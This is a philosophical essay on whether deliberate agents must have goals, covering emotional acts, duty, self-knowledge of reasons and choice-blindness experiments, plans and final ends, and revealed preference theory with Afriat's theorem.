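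A woman who takes one of two tins of soup, without favouring any effect that only that tin could produce, counts against a stronger version of the claim. Aquinas said that an agent not fixed on some effect "would not do this rather than that". He was wrong if "this" and "that" are the two tins. But the woman would have had no reason to reach for the shelf if she had wanted nothing from it.

Sometimes the alternatives differ, but the agent picks one anyway. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought that a traveller could reasonably pick a hotel without comparing the options in detail, to save time and effort. Saving time and effort is one of his goals, along with finding a bed for the night, and it explains why he does not look for a reason to prefer one hotel to another.

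They also suggested, more speculatively, that people may sometimes pick when they make their most important decisions. A student who finds no reason to prefer medicine or law might just pick medicine. She would have no reason for having this goal rather than the other, but she would now want to become a doctor, and that would guide what she did for years. So picking may explain how some people come to have their goals, but it gives no example of a deliberate agent without goals.

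### Acting in the grip of an emotion

Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) discusses emotional acts such as gouging holes in a picture of a hated person, kicking a door out of anger, jumping up and down for joy, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. According to Scarantino and Nielsen's *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015), Hursthouse thought most such acts share three features: they are intentional, the agent does not do them for a reason, and the agent would not have done them without the emotion. She called them arational because she considered them neither rational nor irrational.

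Hursthouse took a reason to be a desire together with a belief that the action serves it, and she could not find a suitable belief in Jane's case. Bloom's *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* quotes her as saying that the belief would have to be "something absurd", perhaps that Joan feels the damage to the picture. Hursthouse also considered two more sensible explanations, that Jane wanted to express her hatred and that she expected to enjoy herself. She rejected both because people often do such things without any separate wish to express a feeling and without expecting pleasure. In her view, Jane simply wanted to gouge holes in the picture. Hursthouse allowed exceptions, such as a parent who rumples a child's hair to show affection.

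Smith, whose Humean theory of motivation requires both a desire and a belief, replied in 1998 that Jane has both. She desires to gouge holes in the picture and believes she can do so just by doing what she is doing. The belief is unusual because it makes the means and the end the same thing. Smith admitted that this explanation was "distinctly unsatisfying", since it leaves out where the desire came from, so he added the emotion to it. Someone in the grip of hatred or grief is disposed to think, desire and do all sorts of things, including gouging holes in a picture.

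Kovach and De Lancey, as reported by Scarantino and Nielsen, ask why the desire is still needed once the emotion is part of the explanation. Scarantino and Nielsen go further, arguing that emotions cause these acts directly, without first producing a desire and a belief. They also doubt that the acts form a single class, since in some the agent pursues the emotion's own goal, while in others the agent redirects that goal, as animals do when their motivations are thwarted or conflict.

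Peter Goldie proposed that Jane really wants to scratch out Joan's eyes but knows that she must not, so she imagines doing it and attacks Joan's picture. Scarantino and Nielsen object that Jane could imagine this without attacking the picture. Goldie conceded that his account does not fit someone who kicks a table in anger, because the kick does not symbolise anything the person would like to do.

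This is mainly a dispute about what causes the action, and the minimal claim is compatible with either side. On Hursthouse's own description, Jane wants to gouge holes in the picture, and this want guides what she does. She attacks Joan's picture rather than the calendar next to it, and if the scissors slip she will probably try again. Her goal is even a future outcome, a ruined picture. The ruined picture serves no further purpose of hers, but the same is true of any final goal.

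A man who kicks a door because it won't shut is a harder case. He might want to shut it or punish it, or he might have no answer when we ask why he kicked it. *Emotional Actions Without Goals* uses cases like this to argue that some emotional actions have no goals, even on Smith's account of goals. On the paper's view, a behaviour is an action if the agent organised it, and an agent can organise a behaviour without a coherent grasp of its aim.

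Suppose this is right about the door. If the man kicked it for no reason, his kick falls outside premise 1, like the idle drumming. If he kicked it for a reason, stating that reason requires mentioning something he favoured, even if it was only kicking the door. Some philosophers think such reasons are common. Salomone-Sehr (2024), in *Emotions and (Allegedly) Arational Actions*, argues that many supposedly arational acts, such as leaping up to touch the leaves of a tree out of joy, are in fact rational. The minimal claim holds in both cases, but in the first only because of how we defined "deliberate".

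### Duty, custom and gratitude

Anyone who thinks such acts are done for reasons still has to say what those reasons could be when the act serves no further purpose. In *Expressive Actions*, Bennett (2016) describes being asked by a funeral director whether he and his brothers would carry their grandfather's coffin or leave it to the staff. They decided to carry it, and he later wondered why. It was the custom, and their mother would have wanted it. They might also have done it to relieve their feelings or to show something to the other mourners. But Bennett thinks these explanations leave out the thought that carrying the coffin was a fitting way to honour their grandfather. It was not a means to some later result. He argues that such acts seem to lack reasons only if we assume that every reason relates a means to an end.

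A critic who believes that all goals are outcomes has a much better case with the brothers. Unlike Jane, they thought the matter over and acted for a reason, yet the coffin would have reached the grave either way.

People who act from duty raise the same difficulty. Suppose the woman learns that her library is about to close and pulp all its books. Nobody will fine her or notice if she keeps the one she has. She takes it back anyway, because she thinks people should return what they borrow. She expects no good to come of it, so it is unclear what her goal is.

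One reply is that she wants the book to be on the library's shelf, if only for a day. This may be true of her, but it does not explain everyone who acts on a rule. Suppose a salesman refuses to lie to a customer, even though he knows that lying would stop two colleagues from telling worse lies. He would lie if he wanted as few lies as possible, but he favours being honest himself.

So the woman and the salesman are better described as each having the goal of acting in a certain way. They need not enjoy acting that way, since a sense of duty is also a pro-attitude.

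Sometimes the agent's reason lies entirely in the past. Anscombe's examples include revenge, where a man kills someone for killing his brother, and gratitude. The revenge will not bring the brother back, and someone who sends a present out of gratitude may want nothing from the recipient. On Singh's reading, Anscombe thought that the past event is a reason, and not just a cause, because the agent sees it as good or bad and sees his own action as doing good or harm. The grateful person therefore does favour something, namely returning a good turn.

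Obedience can be harder to classify. Anscombe thought that when a man says he put something down because someone told him to, there is no sharp line between a reason and a mere mental cause. He did not act deliberately if a shout made him drop it, but if he heard the instruction and decided to comply, he favoured doing as he was told, at least on that occasion.

### Dancing and other activities people pursue for their own sake

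A man dances alone in his kitchen because he likes dancing, not to practise for a competition or lose weight. If we ask what he is dancing for, he may think we have misunderstood what he is doing.

The question is strange partly because the usual order of means and ends is missing. Anscombe held that in practical reasoning, what the agent wants is at a distance from the particular action. The woman packs an umbrella in her hall so that her book will be dry when she gets to the library. But the man in the kitchen has what he wants from the first few steps, and he can stop at any time without leaving anything unfinished.

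This shows that dancing need not be a means to something else, but it doesn't show that dancing is aimless. Near the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that some ends are activities, while others are products separate from the activities that produce them. So the idea that an activity can be a goal was not invented recently to save the minimal claim from counterexamples. Alvarez, following Anscombe, argues that when we want something for its own sake, we still have a reason to want it, which is that we see something good in it. The dancer's reason might be that dancing is fun, and there is no point in asking what the fun is for.

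Alvarez also distinguishes doing something because you like it from doing it because you feel like it. In the first case you expect to enjoy it, which is a reason, while in the second you act on an impulse and may have no reason. So a man who dances because he enjoys it is acting for a reason, and dancing is his goal. Someone who breaks into a few steps while crossing the room may be more like the woman drumming her fingers.

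If "goal" meant a future outcome, the dancer and the salesman would be counterexamples to the minimal claim, and perhaps the brothers carrying the coffin would be too. To say that the salesman seeks the outcome in which he has not lied, or that the dancer seeks the outcome in which he has danced, is to accept the wider sense of "goal", because these outcomes contain nothing beyond the actions themselves.

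### What the wider sense costs

The wider sense makes the minimal claim easier to defend but less informative. Smith's reply to Hursthouse shows how easily we can supply a goal. Whatever an agent does intentionally, we can say that she desired to do it and believed that she was doing it. If that were enough, we would learn nothing about an agent from the minimal claim except that it had acted. Shah's trick of finding a utility function for any policy makes it just as easy to supply a goal for an agent's whole behaviour.

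We can also infer less from a goal in the wider sense. An agent that wants an outcome has some reason to try other means when the first one fails, and to interfere with whatever stands in the way. The salesman wants to be honest, and his colleagues' lies do not make him less honest, so he has no such reason to interfere with them. Although he acts deliberately all day, someone who hears that he "has goals" may therefore be wrong to expect him to try to change the world around him.

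Premise 3 gives the wider sense of "goal" some content, because the premise counts something as a goal only if it guides the agent. The dancer notices when he has lost the beat and adjusts his steps. The salesman rewrites a sentence that is accurate but would mislead the customer. We can check for adjustments like these, but a single act may not show any. The woman stops drumming as soon as something covers the book, and doesn't care, so she gives no sign of adjusting.

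Saying that an agent has a goal is more informative if "goal" is used in the narrower sense, but then we can't say that every agent that acts deliberately has one. The man dancing in his kitchen, for example, may not be trying to bring about anything other than the dancing.

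## Goals an agent cannot state, and goals for the long term

The man dancing in his kitchen could tell us that he likes dancing, but premise 3 does not require agents to be able to state their goals. A toddler reaching for a biscuit fits the premise easily, because he can't yet say much. The premise is more controversial when applied to an articulate adult who sincerely gives the wrong reason for what she did.

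### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought there was a limit to how wrong such a person could be. She held that people know without observation what they are intentionally doing. The woman with the library book does not have to watch her hands to find out that she is packing an umbrella. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'* traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who applied it to our knowledge of how our own limbs are arranged. Anscombe extended it to intentions and to the causes of some movements. Someone who is startled can often say at once what startled her, but she cannot say what caused the muscular jerk she sometimes has when falling asleep, although she knows that it happened.

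Xu's thesis on this account separates three claims: an agent who is intentionally doing something knows that she is doing it, she knows it without observation, and her knowledge is practical. Anscombe explained the third claim by saying that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". She imagined writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She could say what she was writing because she had decided to write it. If the chalk left no mark, what she said would be false, but the mistake would be in the writing, as it was with the shopper who bought margarine. An agent's knowledge also covers only some descriptions of what she does. The woman knows that she is catching the early bus, but she may not know that she is taking the last free seat.

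Davidson denied that people always know what they are intentionally doing. In his example, a man presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know, or even confidently believe, that he is succeeding. If all ten come out legible, Davidson said, the man was certainly making them intentionally. Similarly, a man may intentionally provide for his children by writing a will, yet remain unsure until he dies whether he has succeeded.

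Kneer writes in *Success and Knowledge in action* that philosophers have almost universally rejected Anscombe's thesis because of the carbon-copy example. He wants to save the thesis, but he adds an objection he considers even more powerful. While the man is still writing, there is no fact yet about whether he will succeed, so he cannot know that he will.

A defender of Anscombe might reply that if the man would write the page out again after finding the tenth copy blank, perhaps he does know that he is making ten copies, even though this attempt may fail. If he has only one attempt and the tenth copy depends mostly on luck, it is less obvious that he makes it intentionally. Whoever is right, the man knows that he wants ten copies, even if he doesn't know whether he is succeeding.

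Davidson gave a more relevant example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". You may want to save Charlie pain and also want him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive made you act. This error is easy to understand if reasons are causes, because a person can know that she has two pro-attitudes and misjudge which one produced the action. The woman on the bus might be making the same error. She says she takes the early bus to avoid the queue at the library, but a man she once quarrelled with always takes the later one, and she may be avoiding him without admitting it to herself.

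Some philosophers would not count avoiding the man on the bus as one of the woman's goals. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) says that rain gives him a reason to carry an umbrella because he has the goal of keeping dry. But he thinks a desire that moves someone gives them a goal only if they accept the desire and identify with it. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill the son he loves. Killing his son would not be one of his goals, and he would have no reason at all to do it. In this demanding sense of "goal", the woman does not have the goal of avoiding the man if she would disown the wish to avoid him. In the thin sense that premise 3 uses, she has it as long as she favours avoiding him and this guides her choice of bus.

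### Wrong answers to "Why did you choose that?"

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments, added several small studies of their own, and concluded that people often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgements and behaviour. When asked, people tend to answer from a general theory about what would plausibly cause that judgement or behaviour. Their answers are correct when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible.

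In their best-known study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean–moon". When the researchers later asked them to name a detergent, these students were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

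People can also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a harrowing passage from a novel, but removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. Removing it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports about themselves were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

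The review does not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson said they chose these situations largely because they expected people to make mistakes, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence people had mostly failed too. Others have defended self-reports. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports are a rich source of data when researchers combine them with other evidence. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision, not whether they could introspect on the process of deciding.

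The distinction between causes and goals matters even more here. The shoppers knew they were trying to name the best pair, but they were mistaken about what had swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the shoppers may have had a habit of looking along the row before choosing, which favoured whatever they saw last. Somebody with that habit does not want the right-hand pair because it is on the right, just as the woman buying soup does not want the third tin because it is third. The students were likewise trying to name a detergent, and the word "ocean" helped bring one brand to mind without giving them a new goal.

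One experiment in the review comes closer to showing an error about what a person favours. Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had written freely shifted towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students described their new attitude as their old one. They could say what they now favoured but did not know that it had changed. If goals can shift in this way too, the woman's account of what she wanted last month may be less reliable than her account of what she wants today.

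### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

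Participants noticed at the time on only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. When the researchers also counted people who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Making the two faces less alike did not make people notice more often overall, but letting them take as long as they liked to choose did. Most explained their supposed choice with as much confidence, detail and feeling as they did on ordinary trials. Some of these explanations could not have been true. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might, when shown the other woman, say he had chosen her for her dark hair. A few praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling, apparently because they were still describing the face they had picked. Sauerland (2014) notes in *This is the person you selected* that when the researchers described the procedure to participants, most were confident they would have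 noticed the switch.

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of settings. Hall (2010) found it with tastes and smells, where people detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the alternatives were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. But detection rates vary a great deal:

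- In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones.
- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people detected 40.5% of the occasions on which researchers had altered their ratings.
- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents reported a switch at the time, but more than half did so when asked later.

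What the adolescents said at the time differed from what they said afterwards, so many people may notice a switch and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, examined this by measuring the pupils of 64 people, since pupils widen with surprise. They found that pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the person reported the switch, and concluded that people hesitate to report mismatches they have detected. A wider pupil does not by itself show that the person knew what had happened, and some comparisons involved very few people. Still, together with the later admissions, the result is a good reason to doubt that everyone who said nothing failed to notice the switch.

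On either interpretation, the experiment does not reveal a hidden goal behind the original choice. The participants were trying to pick the more attractive face, as the researchers had asked. Those who missed the switch then invented a reason for a choice they had not made. Those who noticed and kept quiet may have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation, but they would have formed that goal after the choice and could probably have stated it. The experiment shows that a sincere and detailed explanation can be false, which is a reason for caution in interpreting a language model's reports of its preferences.

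Better evidence of an unacknowledged goal would be behaviour that adjusts to serve it. If the woman on the bus is avoiding the man she quarrelled with, she might take the later bus in the weeks when he is on holiday. If he switched to the early bus, she might find that she no longer minded the library queue and move to the later one. The stocking and face experiments did not test for such adjustments. They make it more plausible that people sometimes have goals they cannot report, because they remove the assumption that people always know their reasons, but they do not provide an example of such a goal.

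### From many aims to one

Even if we knew every goal the woman had on the day of her errand, we could not conclude that one lasting goal lay behind them all. That would be like inferring that all letters go to one house because each letter goes to some house, a mistake logicians call a quantifier shift. Let *a* stand for actions and *g* for goals. "Every action has some goal" has the form ∀*a* ∃*g* (*a* aims at *g*), and "there is some goal that every action has" has the form ∃*g* ∀*a* (*a* aims at *g*). The second statement implies the first, but not vice versa.

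Aristotle seems to make this shift in the first sentence of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that every action aims at some good, and that people have therefore rightly described the good as what all things aim at. Anscombe accused him of the same shift when she criticised his proof of a single end.

A more charitable reading is that Aristotle had not yet tried to prove that there is a single end. His remark about the chief good begins with an "if", so he is describing only what a chief good would be, and he still has to show in the rest of the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we have one. The *Eudemian Ethics* also counts against the view that he thought everyone already had a single end. He writes there that anyone who can live by his own choice should set himself a target, such as honour, wealth or culture, and that it is very foolish not to organise one's life around some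 end. He would have had no reason to call this failure foolish if he thought it was impossible.

The single end might also be a whole made up of several things. *Means and Ends* points out that the phrase in Aristotle that translators usually render as "means" covers anything that contributes to an end, including its components. On this view, seeing friends is part of living well, not a tool for achieving it. Kleinig says it is open to dispute whether all of a person's ends fit under something like living well. We could list everything the woman wants and call the list her goal, but it would not guide her the way her wish for a dry book does.

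Aquinas argued for a single last end more directly. He began with a regress like Aristotle's, adding that without a last end a person would desire nothing and never settle on a first step. He then argued separately that nobody can have two last ends at once, because a person's last end is something that would satisfy her completely. If she needed a second thing, the first would not have been enough. Whatever she wants, she wants either as that complete good or as something that leads towards it.

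This argument does not commit the quantifier shift, because it derives the single end from what Aquinas meant by a last end. But it assumes that the woman must want something that would satisfy her completely, and the regress shows only that she must want something for itself. She can want the book back on its shelf for its own sake without expecting that to satisfy all her wants. Aquinas thought that people desire their complete good by nature, and anyone who doubts this can accept the regress and still reject the single end.

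Some modern writers also argue that an agent's goals are unified, on the grounds that a coherent agent must act as if it were maximising one utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests, in what its author calls low-confidence speculation, that human values are instead many influences, each tied to a context.

### Plans that connect one day with the next

People do more than act on one passing want after another, however. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a good account of this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he argued that intending to do something is more than wanting to do it. A desire is one consideration among others in deciding what to do, and forming an intention settles that decision, at least until something gives the agent reason to reconsider.

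If the woman decides on Monday to return the book on Thursday, she then has to work out how to get to the library. She turns down a dental appointment on Thursday morning because she could not keep it and also return the book. She doesn't reopen the question each day. A friend who knows about the plan can arrange to meet her in town. In Bratman's account, plans have these effects because they are stable and because an agent has to keep them consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Plans are also partial, so she can leave the choice of bus until she has heard the forecast. Bratman thought that creatures like us need plans because we have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with our own later actions.

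So a planning agent has goals that outlast a single action, sometimes by decades, but this does not establish the long-term claim. Bratman treated planning as a further ability that some agents with purposes lack, so an agent might act deliberately without making plans. And although a person's plans have to be compatible, they need not serve a common purpose. The woman may plan to return the book, repaint her kitchen and learn Portuguese. She has to fit these plans together because they would all take up her Saturdays, but none of them is for the sake of the others.

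The American philosopher John Dewey would not have expected them to lead to one final destination. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described ends as foreseen consequences that influence deliberation and bring it to a close, and called them "turning points in activity". When the woman decides to return the book, that end stops her deliberating and prompts her to act, and once she has returned it she moves on to something else.

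### What a life without final ends would lack

If deliberate action doesn't require a lasting final goal, we might wonder why anyone should want one. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (published online in 2009), Frankfurt starts from the distinction between means and ends and asks what use it is to have final ends. According to MacIver (2025), Frankfurt thought that we take on final ends for an instrumental purpose, to avoid being bored. According to Knowt's study notes, *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, he held that final ends give our activities direction and make them seem important, and that without them life would be indifferent and boring. He also recognised that working towards an end we value highly can be boring.

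MacIver describes having a means without an end. He has a stock of anecdotes he would like to share, but he feels that they have to be for something and doesn't know what. He could decide that telling them is worth doing for its own sake. If Frankfurt was right, we sometimes have good reason to make that kind of decision, because it gives us something to do.

His argument is about what makes a life go well, so it does not show that every deliberate agent has a lasting final end. The argument would be less interesting if everyone had to have one. A bored man who eats crisps because he likes the taste has a final end while he is eating, which is enough to satisfy the minimal claim, but he has no end that would give him much to do tomorrow.

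This suggests a more serious reading of the woman's remark that she has no goals in life. In his lectures, Frankfurt distinguished wanting things from caring about them and regarding them as important to oneself. Perhaps the woman wants many things but cares deeply about none of them, in which case her errand would not prove her wrong.

### Where the woman's answers stop

The woman packs the umbrella so that she can keep the book dry and return it in good condition. If we ask why that matters, she may say that people should look after what they borrow, and have nothing to add.

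Asking why she did other things leads to different kinds of answers. She bought soup because she was hungry and likes soup. *terminal vs instrumental* makes a similar point about someone who enjoys eating chocolate for its own sake, not for any further consequences. She chose a seat by the window because she enjoys looking at the river. She drummed her fingers for no reason, so there is no further "why" to ask about it.

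At least one of these stopping places is a lasting goal. For thirty years she may have returned whatever she borrowed, and she will probably go on doing so. But this goal does not unify her day, since it has nothing to do with the soup or the river. If we insist that she did all of it to live well, she might agree, but we would learn more by asking what she would give up. She might stand the whole journey to keep the book dry and still refuse to skip lunch for it. Her answers would show how she ranks her goals when they conflict, and she can rank them without having a further goal that they all serve.

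## Inferring preferences from choices

People can be wrong about what they would give up, just as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were wrong about why they liked a pair of stockings. Economists have tended to look instead at what people actually give up. If the woman spends her last two pounds on soup when she could have bought a pie, she has gone without the pie, whatever she says about her reasons. Economists use revealed preference theory to infer from such choices how a person ranks the things she could have had.

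In 1938, Paul Samuelson began the work that led economists to infer preferences from choices. Economists at the time explained purchases by consumers' preferences, which nobody could observe, and most thought nobody could measure utility. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to do without both ideas and derive the same results about demand from assumed restrictions on what people buy. Later economists did almost the reverse, using his restrictions to construct utility functions from purchases.

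### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears, written (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2).

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| Tuesday, prices 2 and 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

On Monday she bought (2, 4) for 10 when (4, 2) would have cost 8, so she seems to prefer (2, 4). On Tuesday she bought (4, 2) for 10 when (2, 4) would have cost 8, which suggests the opposite preference. No ranking of the two baskets fits both choices.

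Samuelson's weak axiom rules out this pattern. Under the axiom, if she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she should buy the other only when she can't afford the first. Formally, let *p*ₜ be the prices on day *t*, *x*ₜ the basket she buys that day, and *p*ₜ·*x* the cost of a basket *x* at those prices. If *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ ≥ *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ and the two baskets differ, then *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ < *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ.

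A shopper who breaks the axiom need not be irrational, since she may have wanted apples on Tuesday for a pie. An article from the Mises Institute quotes the objection that the method assumes constant tastes, not just consistent ones, and that a change of taste is not irrational. The objection's conclusion is that no valid theory can rest on such an assumption. That seems too strong for purchases a day apart, but the concern is fair for purchases ten years apart. Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) lists stable preferences among the idealisations economists make when they explain choices over some period.

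### Longer chains and Afriat's theorem

The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, which is not always enough. Suppose a shop sells tea, coffee and cocoa loose by weight, and the woman has 2 to spend on each visit. On Monday a bag of tea costs 2, coffee 1 and cocoa 3, and she buys the tea. On Tuesday tea costs 3, coffee 2 and cocoa 1, and she buys the coffee. On Wednesday tea costs 1, coffee 3 and cocoa 2, and she buys the cocoa.

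No two of these purchases conflict. For example, she took tea when she could have had coffee, but when she took coffee she could not afford tea. Together, though, the purchases form a cycle, because she chose tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a condition that rules out such cycles, and showed that it gave Samuelson's approach the same implications for demand as the older theory of utility.

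Economists now mostly use a version called the generalised axiom. Write *x*ₛ *R* *x*ₜ if a chain of choices leads from *x*ₛ to *x*ₜ, where at each link she bought one basket when she could have afforded the next. The axiom is that if *x*ₛ *R* *x*ₜ, then *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ. This means that when she bought the basket at the end of the chain, the one at the start was no cheaper. The woman breaks this rule on Wednesday, when she buys cocoa for 2 although tea costs 1. The generalised axiom is more lenient than the weak one, because it lets her buy different baskets on different days if the two cost the same as each other on each day. She may be indifferent between them, as she was between the tins of soup.

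In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that the following three statements about any finite list of purchases are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
2. There are numbers *U*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that *U*ₛ ≤ *U*ₜ + λₜ*p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of purchases.
3. There is a utility function *u*, on which more is better, that ranks each basket she bought at least as high as anything else she could have afforded that day: *u*(*x*ₜ) ≥ *u*(*x*) whenever *p*ₜ·*x* ≤ *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ.

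We can think of *U*ₜ as the utility of the basket she bought on trip *t*, and λₜ as the value of a little extra money that day. For the apples and pears, the inequalities are *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ − 2λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive, so no utility function of this kind fits the two trips.

Now suppose that on Tuesday she had spent her 10 on 1 apple and 8 pears instead. This basket would have cost 17 on Monday, so buying it on Tuesday doesn't conflict with Monday's choice. The inequalities become *U*₂ ≤ *U*₁ + 7λ₁ and *U*₁ ≤ *U*₂ − 2λ₂, and one solution is *U*₁ = 0, *U*₂ = 2 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Afriat's method turns these numbers into a utility function, which gives *a* apples and *b* pears a score of *a* + 2*b* − 10 or 2*a* + *b* − 8, whichever is smaller. Monday's basket scores 0 and Tuesday's scores 2, and on each day no basket she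 could have afforded scores higher than the one she bought.

But *U*₂ = 7 would also have solved the inequalities, and it gives a different function, whose last term is 2*a* + *b* − 3. The two functions disagree about baskets she has not yet chosen between. The first assigns 5 to (5, 5) and 2 to (1, 8), so if we offer her those two baskets, she should take (5, 5). The second assigns them 5 and 7, so she should take (1, 8). The two trips give us no reason to believe one function over the other. More trips would rule out some functions, but a finite list generally leaves many. Researchers who only want to know whether someone's purchases are consistent don't have to choose among them. As Crawford and De Rock (2013) explain in their survey of empirical work, these researchers test a system of inequalities instead of estimating the parameters of an equation.

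The third statement needs the words "on which more is better" because without them, any purchases would fit a utility function that gives every basket the same number. A shopper who was indifferent to everything might buy (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday. Assuming that more is better rules out this explanation. On Monday she could have bought (4, 2) and spent the remaining 2 on another pear, which would have given her (4, 3). She chose (2, 4) instead, and since (4, 3) is better than (4, 2), she must strictly prefer (2, 4) to (4, 2).

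The theorem lets us test whether a shopper's purchases fit a ranking in which she wants more of the goods on sale. Because we assume in this test that she wants something, we can't use the theorem to prove that people have goals.

### The last apple

Options can be much harder to identify at a dinner party than in these examples. A guest who is offered the last apple in the bowl politely declines, but when two apples are left, he takes one. If *x* is having nothing and *y* and *z* are the two apples, he chooses *x* from {*x*, *y*} and *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. This breaks the weak axiom because he has chosen *x* over *y* and then *y* over *x*, though few people would find his behaviour strange.

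The example comes from Sen (1993). *Internal Consistency of Choice* argues that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. We excuse the guest because we know about manners. Luce and Raiffa described a similar case in 1957. A diner orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frogs' legs. He may take the frogs' legs as a sign that the kitchen knows how to cook a steak. The extra option changes his beliefs about the food, whereas the extra apple lets the guest take one without taking the last from the others at the table.

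An economist can reply that we described the guest's options badly. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving another are different options. The guest prefers taking an apple and leaving one to having nothing, and prefers having nothing to taking the last apple. That ranking fits both choices, so they are consistent.

But we can make any inconsistency disappear this way. If we count "(4, 2) on a Monday" and "(4, 2) on a Tuesday" as different options, the shopper with the apples and pears is consistent too, and no purchases could fail the test. We need a way to decide which differences matter. Most of us would say that manners matter to the guest and that the day of the week doesn't matter to the shopper, but we would be relying on what we know about people, as Sen said we must.

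More observation can help. If the guest takes the last apple when he is alone in the kitchen, the presence of other people probably kept him from taking it at the table. But to learn anything from the comparison, we have to assume that he was as hungry in the kitchen as at the table, or that his hunger does not matter.

### Choices and beliefs

A person can choose one thing over another without preferring it. Suppose a man who wants to get better could drink a glass of water, but instead drinks poison from a bottle in a dark bathroom cabinet, believing it is medicine. He chose the poison over the water, but he does not prefer being poisoned to drinking water.

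Daniel Hausman has long made this kind of objection. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. In his view, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so we cannot infer people's preferences from their choices unless we know their beliefs. Davidson likewise explains an action by pairing a pro-attitude with a belief, but here the observer has only the action and must infer both.

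*Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* gives an example in which the same choices can support opposite conclusions about a person's preferences, depending on his beliefs. A man will win one kind of berry if a coin lands heads and another kind if it lands tails. After six heads in a row, he asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads. After six tails in a row, he asks for the opposite. If he believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, and vice versa, he is putting the blueberries where he expects to win them, so he likes blueberries more. If he believes that runs tend to continue, we should infer that he likes huckleberries more. And if he just enjoys betting on a change, we can't infer which berry he prefers.

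Hausman adds that people have preferences among things they never get to choose between. When the woman votes in a council election, she chooses between names, but she cares about who wins, which is not up to her. Her past votes help us predict her vote among new candidates only because they are evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities. Game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) relies on such preferences, since each player has to rank outcomes that another player will settle.

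### Why some economists want only choices

Defenders of revealed preference have replied to such objections in two different ways. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the more radical position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005). Dietrich and List (2016), who criticise them in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, read them as holding that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

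They defend this with an argument that Noahpinion (2015), an economics blog, quotes at length. Suppose a psychologist proposes a new theory of how people decide. Economists can test the theory by looking at choices if it makes new predictions about behaviour, and they don't need it otherwise. Similarly, a doctor can't find out how much a patient dislikes risk from a physical examination, because only the patient's choices can reveal that.

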